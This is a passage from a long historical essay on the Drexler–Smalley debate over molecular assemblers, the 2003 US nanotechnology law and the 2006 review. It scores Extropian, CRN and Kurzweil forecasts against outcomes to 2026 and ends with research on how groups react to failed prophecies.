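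4. It pulls away, breaking the other half, and the atom stays on the diamond.

Nobody had carried out this reaction in a laboratory, but the calculation was a good answer to the claim that a "sticky finger" could never release its atom.

Smalley argued that mechanical fingers could not place individual atoms, and Drexler called this a straw man. The charge was fair for Drexler's technical papers, which had proposed positioning molecules since 1981, but less so for *Engines of Creation*, the book from which Smalley knew the idea. In it, Drexler had promised machines that would bond atoms a few at a time in almost any stable pattern.

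### What the letters settled

In his first reply, Smalley agreed that a machine using something like enzymes could do precise chemistry, and asked how it would work. Drexler responded by describing a desktop factory, and the Foresight Institute gave more answers in *Is the Revolution Real?*, a rebuttal on its website.

| Smalley's objection | Reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The machine would need a supply of enzymes and a way to replace damaged ones | The factory would contain no enzymes; computers, conveyors and spare parts would deal with supply and errors | Answered in outline |
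| Enzyme-like tools need a liquid, and with water they could make little beyond "the meat and bone of biology" | Many natural enzymes work in solvents without water, and some work on vapours | Smalley was wrong about the liquid, but no known enzyme builds diamond |
| Pushing molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction | Change the molecules, their positions or the product | Answered by calculation for a few reactions |
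| Very few reactions will work reliably | Chemists already make a vast range of structures by other methods | Not answered |
| Drexler has no working strategy | Use self-assembled molecular machines to build better ones, in stages | A plan without results |

The fourth objection matters most. Changing the product whenever a reaction fails is sensible engineering, but each change narrows the range of things the factory can make, and Drexler's larger promises, from cell repair to diamond rocket engines, depended on a wide range.

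The reactions would also have to be extremely reliable. If one misplaced atom would ruin a machine of a billion atoms, Drexler's 1986 figure for an assembler, the factory could misplace only about one atom in ten billion and still have a 90% chance of building the machine correctly. Spare parts would relax that limit, but a process that went wrong "most of the time", as Smalley expected, would be useless. Drexler replied that well-chosen reactions could be as reliable as the switches in a computer and run about a million times a second. He wrote that his analysis in *Nanosystems* had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", but few chemists had examined it.

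Each side tried to leave the burden of proof with the other. Smalley treated Drexler's failure to supply a working strategy as a tacit admission that the idea could not work, which doesn't follow. The Foresight Institute claimed that any major error "would by now be well known", which also counted silence as evidence. Each side also had its own claim to prove. Smalley said assemblers were impossible, so he had to show that no design could work, but he showed only that machines with atom-sized fingers would fail. Drexler wanted a national engineering programme, which required experiments showing that enough reactions would work. He had the stronger argument about impossibility, but he didn't show that the factory could be built.

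### Why Smalley turned against the assembler

Smalley told Drexler that reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991 was "the trigger event that started my own journey in nanotechnology". In the 1999 article he still described his dream as making materials "perfect down to the last atom". But he rejected the machine Drexler proposed for this, arguing that chemistry required more control than a mechanical arm could provide.

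The Foresight Institute suggested another motive, which was that Joy's essay made Smalley fear for the government funding of his own research, so he tried to dismiss the danger by calling assemblers impossible. This has some support from Baum, who also reports that Smalley thought speculation about the dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. In his last letter, Smalley described reading 30 essays by Houston school pupils. Nearly half of the writers assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children," he wrote.

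Concern about funding is unlikely to be the only reason Smalley opposed molecular manufacturing, because MIT Technology Review reported his chemical objection about controlling a dozen neighbouring atoms in March 1999, a year before Joy's essay. That concern may still explain why he argued so publicly and so harshly.

### The study that Congress dropped

In his open letter, Drexler asked for an independent scientific review, and for a few months he seemed likely to get one. On 9 April 2003 Christine Peterson, the Foresight Institute's president, told the House Science Committee about pollution-free manufacturing and materials that would make space travel cheap. On 1 May the committee accepted an amendment from Representative David Wu by voice vote. Under the House bill, the National Academy of Sciences would have tried to reach a consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible.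 If it was, the academy would also have estimated when it might become commercial and recommended a research agenda. The House passed the bill on 7 May by 405 votes to 19, according to a legislative summary from the National Institutes of Health.

In the final version, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003), Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years and asked instead for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" was feasible. Biologists already knew that it was, because they had observed ribosomes assembling themselves for decades. Congress had removed only the study proposed in the House bill, though a favourable result could have led to funding. People sometimes describe the change as a loss of research money for molecular manufacturing, but the House bill had set none aside.

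Editors at the industry newsletter *TNT Weekly* at first assumed that politicians had confused two similar terms. Howard Lovy, the journalist who wrote the blog Nanobot (2003), told them that the wording was deliberate, and other well-placed people then told them the same. They explained this in an issue that the Foresight Institute reproduced in *TNT Weekly deletion of MNT study from nano bill is a farce* (2003). MNT stands for molecular nanotechnology, another name for Drexler's programme. The editors added that even sceptics had thought the original study fair.

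The Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* quotes Mark Modzelewski of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group that had backed the bill. He acknowledged that self-assembly was already known to work, doubted that the study would touch molecular manufacturing, "knowing the parties influencing the study", and dismissed "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions". Yet Congress kept a clause requiring a study of whether self-replicating nanoscale machines needed safety standards, though it did not ask whether anyone could build them.

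The printed debate appeared on 1 December, too late to have caused the change. The law's legislative history shows that both chambers had passed the final text by 20 November. Smalley's 2001 article and his position in the field may still have influenced the people who drafted the law. On 9 December Rawstern (2003), the editor of the trade site Nanotechnology Now, urged readers to ask their representatives for the missing study.

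### The 2006 review

The National Research Council, the academy's research arm, considered Drexler's proposal even though Modzelewski had expected the new wording to exclude the subject. Its committee held a workshop of experts in February 2005 and split its assigned question in two. It first considered ordinary self-assembly, and then whether chemistry at chosen sites could support large-scale manufacturing, which was close to what Drexler had proposed.

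In its chapter on self-assembly, the committee accepted that engineers could calculate how molecular manufacturing systems might perform, but concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict their range of reactions, error rates or speed, which the letters had left open. According to extracts the Foresight Institute published in *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found that experiments to support such predictions did "not appear to exist". It called the theoretical work "visionary engineering analysis", but it did not call molecular manufacturing impossible and said that experiments leading to a demonstration would be appropriate.

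Supporters could fairly cite this against Smalley's claim of impossibility. But the Foresight Institute's headline was a little generous. The committee had described what kind of research would be suitable but had not proposed the coordinated engineering programme that Drexler wanted. It also placed the burden of proof on those seeking funding, who would have to test their models in the laboratory.

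### The retreat from grey goo

While defending the assembler, Drexler also tried to separate it from the disaster he had made famous, in which self-replicating machines run out of control. In his second letter to Smalley, he wrote that his factories would contain "no swarms of roaming, replicating nanobots". In January 2004 he stated that self-replicating machines were unnecessary and should have a smaller role in discussions of nanotechnology. Later that year he and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, made the technical case in "Safe exponential manufacturing", arguing that a factory's machinery need not be able to move around or feed on natural materials.

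Self-copying was meant to make manufacturing fast enough. In his 2001 article, Smalley calculated that a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would take 19 million years to make about 30 grams of anything, so a useful factory would need an enormous number of machines. Phoenix and Drexler kept the exponential growth but applied it to factories under human control. If each factory made one copy of itself a day, one factory could become a billion in 30 days, and the owners could stop the growth by cutting off the supply of prepared chemicals.

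Drexler had described such factories in *Nanosystems* in 1992, and had favoured specialised production lines even before that, so the emphasis changed more than the design did, although the timing makes the change look like a concession to Smalley and Joy. The change didn't make the technology safe. In its rebuttal, the Foresight Institute said that dangerous replicators would take deliberate effort to build and had little practical use, and that weapons were the more realistic fear. Drexler still thought that failing to develop molecular manufacturing would amount to "unilateral disarmament".

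The retreat shows that people could accept one of the best-known forecasts about assemblers, abundance from self-copying factories, without accepting another, grey goo. By then, though, many people knew the idea mainly through its most frightening version.

### Three explanations of the defeat

One explanation is that the chemistry was too hard. Mark Reed, who studied nanoscale electronics at Yale, told MIT Technology Review that there had been "no experimental verification for any of Drexler's ideas", and the 2006 committee reached a similar conclusion seven years later. Private companies such as Zyvex and laboratories abroad could try without the NNI's approval, but none had built an assembler by 2006. This would be stronger evidence if any of them had made a large, well-funded attempt. Difficulty also doesn't explain why anyone wanted to stop a study, since sceptics who were confident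 of the answer had little to fear from one.

Muehlhauser (2017) offers another explanation in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, which compares molecular nanotechnology with cryonics. He thinks that advocates of both sought popular attention before they had done much technical work. Drexler did publish a scientific article five years before his popular book, but his technical book, *Nanosystems*, came six years after it. Muehlhauser also thinks that advocates in both fields disparaged the neighbouring sciences. Chemists and cryobiologists then worked to keep them out. Donald Eigler of IBM, whose laboratory moved single atoms, dismissed Drexler's ideas as "nanofanciful notions", and the Foresight Institute wrote that some chemists seemed "confused and threatened".

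Muehlhauser says he is very uncertain whether these mistakes had much effect. His detailed examples of exclusion come from cryonics, where cryobiologists changed a society's bylaws to keep cryonicists from joining. He also dates the creation of the NNI to 2003, but it was created in 2000, so Drexler's programme had been outside the initiative for years before Congress dropped the study.

J. Storrs Hall, a nanotechnology researcher who later led the Foresight Institute, blames established scientists in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?* He says they took over the name and the money, then shut out the people whose vision had attracted both. The 2003 law is the best evidence, because Modzelewski admitted that influential people didn't want the subject studied. The original Senate bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2003), also referred to building machines "atom-by-atom or molecule-by-molecule",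 language much like Drexler's. The Foresight Institute claimed that none of the billions in government funding had gone directly to molecular manufacturing.

But these scientists were doing more than relabelling old work to claim Drexler's money. Microscopes that could image single atoms dated from the early 1980s, Smalley had discovered a new form of carbon in 1985, and a Japanese engineer, Norio Taniguchi, had used the word "nanotechnology" in 1974. Hall's explanation is convincing about why there was no study, but weaker about why there was no assembler. The lack of laboratory results explains the latter better, although hostility and a lack of funding probably made results harder to get.

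Hall's explanation allows that Drexler may have been right about the physics, but it creates a problem for anyone who uses it to defend his forecasts. In 1986 Drexler predicted that competition would drive the technology forward regardless. If a few scientists and lobbyists could hold it back by controlling one country's research budget, that prediction was wrong.

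## What the forecasts said and what happened, checked to 2026

Drexler set no deadline for his prediction that competition would drive the technology forward. He and others in these groups did set deadlines for many of their forecasts, and most of those dates have now passed. A fair score depends on the exact claim, the date and how sure the forecaster was. If something predicted for 2020 didn't happen, a forecaster who called it almost certain made a worse mistake than one who called it possible.

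### The dated forecasts

At a Senate hearing in 1992, Al Gore asked Drexler what advances he would expect by 2010 if molecular nanotechnology got the kind of support biotechnology had received over the previous ten years. Drexler replied that fifteen years, or about 2007, "would not be surprising" for major, large-scale applications. The support never came, which partly excuses his forecast. But he said this was the answer he commonly gave, and he offered similar dates at other times.

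In 1995 Drexler, the computer scientist Nick Szabo and five other Extropians estimated when a list of advances would arrive, including indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that would consume asteroids. Neither of these exists in 2026, so any estimate that put either one earlier was wrong. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about technological progress, has since published a retrospective on the forecasts.

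The most confident dates came from the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (CRN), founded in December 2002 to prepare for molecular manufacturing. Treder (2005), in *A Time to Prepare*, wrote that the technology might arrive by 2010, "likely will by 2015, and almost certainly will by 2020". Treder (2006), in *Predicting the Future*, said CRN had "solid grounds" for the two later dates. When Treder (2008), *CRN at Five Years Old*, appeared, CRN had moved all three dates back by about five years, so the expected wait was as long as when it was founded. CRN's research director, Chris Phoenix, had allowed more time in the Kurzweil Library's *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), which quotes him as having "very little doubt" that the technology would arrive within three decades, and perhaps in as little as ten years.

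In 1988 Mike Darwin and Steve Harris predicted in *Cryonics* magazine what medicine would be like in 2008. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil wrote that within ten years medical progress would add more than a year to life expectancy every year. Ball's *Techno-pipe dreams* quotes Kurzweil's 2005 forecast about Drexler's technology, which was that nanotechnology-based manufacturing devices would be able to make almost any physical product in the 2020s.

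| Forecaster | Made | Claim | Target date | Confidence | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1986 | Molecular technology spreads across the world | 1996–2036 | A wide range | Not yet |
| Darwin and Harris | 1988 | A detailed picture of future medicine | 2008 | Not given as odds | Mostly wrong |
| Drexler | 1992 | Major, large-scale applications | 2007 | "would not be surprising" | Missed |
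| Vinge | 1993 | Superhuman intelligence | 2005–2030 | Surprised if outside the range | Open |
| Smalley | 1995 | Assembler | 2000 | A single date | Missed, unless the word is read loosely |
| Drexler | 1995 | Assembler | 2015 | A single date | Missed |
| Seven Extropians | 1995 | Indefinite lifespans; asteroid eaters | One date from each person | Best estimates | Neither exists |
| Drexler, as reported on the Extropians' list | 1998 | First assembler | 2008–2023 | A range | Missed |
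| Kurzweil | 2001 | Life expectancy rises by over a year each year | 2011 | "will" | Missed |
| Phoenix | 2003 | Molecular manufacturing | 2013–2033 | "very little doubt" about the later date | Not yet |
| CRN | 2005 | Molecular manufacturing | 2010, 2015, 2020 | "might", "likely", "almost certainly" | All missed |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Devices that make almost any product | 2020s | "will" | None so far |
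| CRN | 2008 | Molecular manufacturing | 2010–15, 2015–20, 2020–25 | "might", "more plausibly", "almost certainly" | All missed |

The table omits O'Neill's forecasts of space colonies and Yudkowsky's first dates for AI, described earlier, which were also wrong. Four forecasts in the table still have time to come true, although the three that depend on molecular manufacturing would need very rapid progress.

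CRN's record is the worst of these because of its confidence. A common way to score a forecast is to turn it into a probability and square its distance from the result, counting an event that didn't happen as 0. If "might", "likely" and "almost certainly" meant 30%, 70% and 95%, CRN's original dates score 0.09, 0.49 and 0.90, an average of 0.49. Lower is better, and a forecast of 50% each time would have scored 0.25. Treder's 2005 article made the forecast conditional on the theory being right, and added that "no one has discovered a problem with it yet". Treder took the absence of published objections as evidence, as the Foresight Institute's circle did.

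Mainstream planners also set dates, but their forecasts are harder to prove wrong. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* predicted that the field would expand after 2015–2020 to include "molecular nanosystems", networks of molecules and larger molecular structures. A 2004 article about the American government's plans, excerpted by the Foresight Institute, predicted a generation of products based on self-assembly at several scales from about 2010. A supporter and a sceptic could look at the same laboratories today and disagree about whether either forecast had come true. Treder believed that mainstream scientists had moved from "never" to "perhaps around 2030 or so", but he didn't name anyone who held that view.

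### The 1995 *Wired* poll

In August 1995 *Wired* magazine asked five people to predict when five developments would happen. The five people were Drexler, Smalley, the chemist Robert Birge, the materials scientist Donald Brenner, and J. Storrs Hall, who later led the Foresight Institute.

| Development | Birge | Brenner | Drexler | Hall | Smalley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular assembler | 2005 | 2025 | 2015 | 2010 | 2000 |
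| Nanocomputer | 2040 | 2040 | 2017 | 2010 | 2100 |
| Cell repair | 2030 | 2035 | 2018 | 2050 | 2010 |
| Commercial product | 2002 | 2000 | 2015 | 2005 | 2000 |
| Nanotechnology laws | 1998 | 2036 | 2015 | 1995 | 2000 |
| Years between first and last | 42 | 40 | 3 | 55 | 100 |

Smalley gave the earliest date for an assembler, though six years later he told readers of *Scientific American* that one could not work. He may have changed his mind. But the poll defined an assembler loosely, so the five respondents may not have had the same machine in mind, and Smalley could have been thinking of something much simpler than Drexler's programmable builder. His other answers support this reading, since he expected cell repair by 2010 but no nanocomputer until 2100. That order would be odd if he thought an assembler would soon be able to build both.

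Drexler thought everything else depended on the assembler, and his answers fit that theory closely. He put the assembler, the first product and the first laws in the same year, with the nanocomputer two years later and cell repair a year after that. The other four spread their answers over 40 to 100 years. Birge, Brenner and Hall all expected a commercial product before the assembler, so they evidently thought nanotechnology could make money without one. They were right under the broad definition of nanotechnology that the government adopted in 2000, and companies were soon selling products that contained very small particles.

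The poll is better evidence of how its five respondents reasoned than of what experts believed. Their dates for the assembler average 2011, but they span 25 years, and five different people could have produced a very different average. Pescovitz, the journalist behind the poll, reported in a 1997 newspaper article, *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer*, that practical applications "remain scarce".

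### Why five misses can amount to one

All five of Drexler's dates passed without the molecular technology he had in mind. The damage to his reputation as a forecaster should depend on whether he made five separate mistakes or a single mistake that affected all five dates.

Suppose a reader thinks Drexler is equally likely to be a good forecaster, whose predictions come true 70% of the time, or a poor one, whose predictions come true 20% of the time. If his five predictions are independent, a good forecaster would miss all of them 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵) and a poor one 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so five misses should lower the reader's confidence that he is a good forecaster from 50% to less than 1%. But if all five depend on the assembler, they fail together whenever it fails, which has a 30% chance of happening if he is a good forecaster and an 80% chance if he is a poor one. The reader's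 confidence should then fall only to 27%.

Drexler's case is close to the second calculation. Without an assembler, nobody could test whether his cell-repair machines would have worked, so their absence is almost no evidence about his understanding of cells. It is still slight evidence, because cell repair required more than an assembler and so was always less likely to arrive than the assembler alone. A good forecaster would have allowed for that by giving a later date or a lower probability. Drexler allowed three years between the assembler and cell repair, which seems too short even if the assembler had arrived on time.

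The same rule must apply to successes. In the discussion under *Assessing Kurzweil*, a review of Kurzweil's predictions, a commenter imagines four statements, the last three of which depend on the first. If all four are correct, a forecaster can claim four hits, but if the first is wrong, he may prefer to count the whole group as one miss. Another commenter points out that someone could make 1,000 predictions about computer performance, one a minute, and they would almost certainly be all right or all wrong. If an assembler had appeared in 2015, Drexler would have deserved credit for one very good forecast and a little extra for the rest.

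Even if dependent failures are counted only once, the forecasters made at least three separate mistakes, about the price of reaching orbit, the difficulty of molecular construction and the pace of medicine. O'Neill's launch cost estimates did not depend on assemblers. Darwin and Harris were predicting the medicine of the next twenty years, which depended much more on ordinary research than on molecular machines, and they were still too optimistic. Kurzweil based his 2001 claim about lifespans on a trend, writing that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy annually, when the figure for the United States was about 0.2 years. All three mistakes were in the direction of optimism, which is evidence against the forecasters' judgement that the number of missed dates alone does not provide.

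### What they got right

In a comment published by Roots of Progress, More replied to a writer who thought the Extropians had disbanded without directly accomplishing much. He said that people from the community "created Bitcoin, developed AI and neural nets, and many other things".

The claim about digital money is the strongest. *Extropy* was publishing articles on electronic cash by 1993, and Bitcoin began operating in 2009. Some Extropians helped to make Bitcoin work, and one of them, Hal Finney, received the first Bitcoin payment. Nobody has established who created Bitcoin, but Finney, Szabo and Wei Dai, three of the people most often suggested, were all active in the movement.

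They were also right about the importance of computer networks. In his 1986 book, Drexler proposed publishing linked documents electronically, some years before the World Wide Web. He was partly right, since he cared most about showing readers the best criticism of each page, and the Web has no built-in way to do that. Hanson's idea futures now exist as real-money markets on elections and other events.

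More's claim about AI needs more qualification. Researchers built neural networks in the 1950s, decades before *Extropy*, and most of the people who made them successful had no connection with the movement. But the Extropians and singularitarians can claim to have expected machines to match people at a wide range of intellectual work when that opinion was unfashionable. The exam and olympiad results described earlier bear out much of that expectation.

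These successes are hard to score because few began as dated forecasts. A group that discusses hundreds of ideas can point to some that worked, and its members will remember those best. More also moved from discussing what the community expected to discussing what its members built, and taking part in a project is different from predicting it.

The forecasts that did best were about digital cash, networks and AI, which all run on ordinary computer chips and can spread as software, while those that failed required rebuilding matter, living tissue or a launch industry. Of the six promises attached to the assembler, AI was the least connected to it and has come closest to being fulfilled.

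Drexler correctly argued in 1981 that engineers could design proteins before they could predict how natural ones fold. Protein design is now an established field, and David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Drexler saw it as the first step towards an assembler, but designers have mostly used it to make drugs, vaccines and enzymes, and have shown little interest in the next steps.

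### How other forecasters did

Kurzweil offers the best comparison, because he shared many of these expectations and made enough predictions to count. Grades of his record differ enormously.

| Who graded | What they graded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | His own predictions, in two counts | 102 of 108 correct; 127 of 147 correct |
| Nine volunteers | 172 predictions for 2009 | 42% true or weakly true, 46% false or weakly false |
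| A second group of volunteers | The same predictions | 30% true or weakly true, 57% false or weakly false |
| The programmer Dan Luu | A list of predictions on Wikipedia | 7% accurate |

Armstrong recruited the nine volunteers for *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), and Malo Bourgon set up the second group separately. Both groups graded predictions from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. Armstrong concluded from the combined results that Kurzweil was an acceptable forecaster "with very poor self-assessment". That judgement depends on how surprising the predictions were. For example, the volunteers separately graded the predictions that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, so Kurzweil scored 50% on the pair despite getting the interesting part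 wrong.

Some of the disagreement comes from timing. A commenter revisiting Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 noticed that several about software, such as live captions and translation during conversation, had come true only in the previous few years. The commenter thought Kurzweil consistently overestimated how much hardware and biology would change and did much better on software. The Extropians' record shows the same pattern, so their hits and misses are less likely to have been luck.

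An older and more conventional group shows the same split. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation, published 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. A later panel of eight experts judged about 45% of them accurate, according to *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016). The best-rated included cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite broadcasting. Two of the four worst were nearly the same forecast, human hibernation for hours or days and human hibernation for months or years.

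Kahn and Wiener said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers whether they meant something weaker than expecting 90–95% to come true. But they also published a second list of "less likely" developments, which they rated as even bets, give or take a factor of five. That range goes up to odds of five to one, or 83%, so they must have thought each item on the main list more likely than that. Muehlhauser seems right to conclude that they were hugely overconfident, and they had none of the Extropians' emotional stake in living for centuries.

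Luu reviewed a set of well-known futurists and found that their records were very poor. He put the physicist Michio Kaku's accuracy at 3% and that of Patrick Dixon, the best of those he could score, at 10%, but he gave two forecasters outside that set, the software engineer Steve Yegge and the economist Bryan Caplan, 50% and 100%. Luu admits that he chose the successful forecasters from memory, so their scores don't show how common success is. Caplan's score also came mainly from betting against other people's rash predictions. Anyone can be highly accurate by predicting that dramatic things won't happen, but would have missed Bitcoin and modern AI by doing so.

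*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. Experts contradicted one another, and their dates were much like those of non-experts and of earlier forecasters who had already been proved wrong. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. In nanotechnology, Drexler gave the Senate a timeline of fifteen years, and ScienceBlog's *Scenario Series Depicts Nanotech Revolution* describes a later CRN project that also looked 15 years ahead. Forecasters in both fields may have favoured such periods because they are short enough to matter to an audience but too long for anyone to check the forecast soon. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five famous cases, including both sceptical and hopeful arguments, and found that experts were generally overconfident.

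The futurist communities therefore made a common error, since professional forecasters with government clients also expected too much too soon, especially outside computing. The percentages can't show whether the Extropians were better or worse forecasters than Kahn or Kurzweil, because the Extropians' surviving forecasts are mostly about the most ambitious technologies, while Kahn's and Kurzweil's longer lists also include easy ones.

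### Mechanosynthesis in 2026

Supporters of molecular manufacturing had hardly any experiments to discuss for decades, but now they have some. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team built small carbon structures by pressing molecules against a surface. The team works for CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa and includes Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, who had spent decades defending the idea on paper.

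A scanning tunnelling microscope normally moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. In the inverted version, the moving part is a flat silicon chip, and tall molecules standing on the surface below do the job of the tip. Each molecule has three legs, a cage containing a germanium atom and, at the top, a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. At 4 degrees above absolute zero, the researchers proceed as follows:

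1. They use voltage pulses to remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip, which leaves two reactive silicon atoms exposed.
2. They raise the voltage to knock the iodine off a molecule, exposing its carbon pair.
3. They line up the molecule with the target, set the voltage to zero and bring the two surfaces together. They go 50 trillionths of a metre deeper on each attempt and check the result with an image.
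4. A carbon atom bonds to the silicon. As the surfaces separate, the bond between carbon and germanium breaks, and the carbon pair stays on the chip.
5. They move to a fresh molecule to inspect the result and add the next pair.

Simulations support this account of how the bonds form and break, and the images match the simulations. The largest pattern is an X made of nine carbon pairs. The researchers also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms. The finished structures stayed intact for days to weeks.

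The tool reliably let go of the carbon, which answers Smalley's "sticky fingers" objection for at least one reaction. The team also says that the same technique had previously removed hydrogen atoms. Charles Musgrave won the first Feynman Prize in 1993 for a computer model of that task. *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), a preprint from the following month, covers both adding and removing atoms.

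The experiment does not answer Smalley's question about how many reactions will work, or how reliably. The team placed a single carbon pair correctly in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93%. Building two four-atom chains side by side took four steps with success rates of 93%, 97%, 92% and 84%, so a builder who couldn't correct mistakes would finish about 70% of the time. Even the 7% error rate for a single pair is hundreds of millions of times too high for the billion-atom machine considered earlier. Every transfer also uses up a molecule, a laboratory microscope positions everything, and nothing in the experiment copies itself.

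Outsiders disagree about how much the result changes. John Clark (2026), in *The biggest advance in Nanotechnology in decades*, told the Extropians' present-day discussion list that it proved the sceptics wrong. He checked his view by asking Google's chatbot Gemini to assess the paper, which is less reliable than asking a chemist. Hackaday's *Mechanosynthesis Of Atomic Carbon Structures Using Inverted-Mode STM* (2026) called the result another step towards advanced nanotechnology but "not quite yet" a molecular assembler. The statistician Cosma Shalizi was persuaded by *Engines of Creation* around 1990 but had stopped believing in its vision by 2004. In *Nanotechnology*, his notes on the subject, updated in July 2026, he writes that molecular technology has "very much not developed along Drexlerian lines", and that even people inspired by Drexler have turned to wetter and more chemical methods.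 He still credits the vision with bringing real nanotechnology about sooner.

Clark has a point about the chemistry, because Smalley went further than the evidence allowed when he said such a machine was impossible. But Shalizi is more convincing on the state of the field. Guiding reactive molecules into place was the third step in the six-step argument Drexler had made by 1986. The first good demonstrations with carbon came forty years later, by a different route from the protein machines he described. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that studied the technology's risks, found little consensus on whether it was feasible or when, if ever, anyone might develop it. The new experiments strengthen the case that it is feasible but provide no basis for predicting when.

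### AI came first

Clark wrote that he had wondered for years whether AI or nanotechnology would arrive first, and that about four years earlier he had learned it was AI. How far AI has come depends on the definition. Vinge forecast intelligence greater than human. Machines now outperform most people on many difficult tests, but people still set the goals of AI research and supervise much of the work. Vinge's range runs to the end of 2030, a little over four years from now, and his forecast is the only one in the table that looks better than it did ten years ago.

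Whether AI or molecular weapons come first matters because Yudkowsky's 1999 case for hurrying AI assumed that the weapons would arrive first otherwise. AI systems are now far beyond any he could have used then, but molecular weapons are still not close. The most advanced mechanosynthesis places carbon atoms two at a time.

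## How the communities reacted when their dates passed

Few people in these groups plainly admitted they had been wrong when a date passed. Their reactions are relevant to today's camps, because forecasters who learn from a mistake deserve more trust than those who explain it away. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, proposed the best-known theory of how believers react, which is that they preach harder than before. The evidence for that theory has turned out to be unreliable.

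### The flying-saucer group of 1954

Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages by guiding her hand as she wrote. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. Psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to be believers and waited with the others for the saucers, which never came. Early on the 21st, Martin wrote down a new message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had refused most interviews then contacted the press themselves.

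Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when a belief conflicts with something else they know. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy can't easily stop believing it. Finding an excuse eases the discomfort, and so does winning converts, whose agreement makes the belief seem more likely to be true. Festinger and his coauthors expected this only when members believe deeply, have taken steps that are hard to undo, have made a specific prediction, face undeniable evidence against it, and have other believers to support them.

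*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) disputes the story, drawing partly on Festinger's newly unsealed papers. The group had been recruiting for months. In spring 1954 Martin wrote out messages telling her to spread the news, and in August her follower Charles Laughead wrote to more than fifty editors and publishers. According to *When Prophecy Fails*, apparently none of them printed his letter, but the magazine *Roundhouse* did so in September.

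Riecken also helped cause the events he was studying. Members treated him as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When no saucers came, he pressed them to admit that the prophecy had failed and mocked Martin's first explanation. He went outside, came back and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin wrote the message about the flood only after that. Riecken wrote in his notes that he had "precipitated" the scene in the house.

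The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the spacemen to pick her up physically. She later taught new followers under another name, and none of the 24 volumes of teachings they compiled describes or defends the prediction.

Kelly argues convincingly that nobody should cite Martin's group as proof that failed prophecy makes people preach harder. Some of his examples of early recruiting are weak because they date from 18 December or later, after a first promised rescue had failed, but those from spring and summer came before it. He goes too far in saying that Martin recanted. She reinterpreted the prophecy, as did Laughead, who suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted".

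Both also kept believing in messages from space. Kelly doesn't count this as persistence, because the original study was about belief in the specific prophecy. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that their commitment to UFOs deepened after the failure, and that the study's flaws weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance less than Kelly thinks. Gulyas's first point matters more for bundled beliefs, because people can give up one prediction and keep the outlook that made it attractive, as Keith Henson did when he lost confidence in O'Neill's route to space.

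### Later studies of failed dates

Other researchers looked for the surge in preaching and mostly did not find it. In 1980 about 150 members of a small Baha'i sect, based in Montana, planned to enter fallout shelters because their leader, Leland Jensen, had predicted nuclear war for 5:55 p.m. on 29 April. Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins judged that the sect met all five of Festinger's conditions (*When The Bombs Drop*, 1983), yet conviction and recruiting fell afterwards. Members in one shelter left quietly. Others went to a restaurant with one of the researchers and never mentioned the bombs. Some took months to admit how badly the failure had shaken them.

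Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, had made twenty such predictions by 1995. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) counted seven kinds of explanation for the failures, including a miscalculated date, a reprieve from God and a test of faith. After each failure the two leaders issued more press releases and urged members to find recruits, much as Festinger would have expected. Ordinary members generally got on with their lives instead, and they had begun attaching disclaimers to the predictions years before their leaders did. An outsider who read only the press releases would have badly overestimated how much the members still believed.

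Kelly also cites a 1962 study of a Pentecostal group as one that failed to find lasting conviction. But as Balch and colleagues summarise it, 103 people stayed in shelters for 42 days, came out with their beliefs intact and did not try to convert anybody. Believers can evidently keep their conviction without preaching it. Stone (2009), in *Prophecy and Dissonance*, complains that scholars had reduced Festinger's theory to the question of whether believers recruit.

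Scholars also disagree about whether groups survive. Melton argues in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985) that a prediction is rarely the main thing holding a religious group together, so a failed prediction tends to strengthen the group. When he wrote *When Prophecy Fails and Faith Persists* (1999), Dawson knew of no group that began recruiting after a failed prophecy and then collapsed, although Martin's group would be one if Festinger's account were true. Kelly replies in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023) that collapse is the most common outcome, and that scholars miss it because collapsed groups are harder to study.

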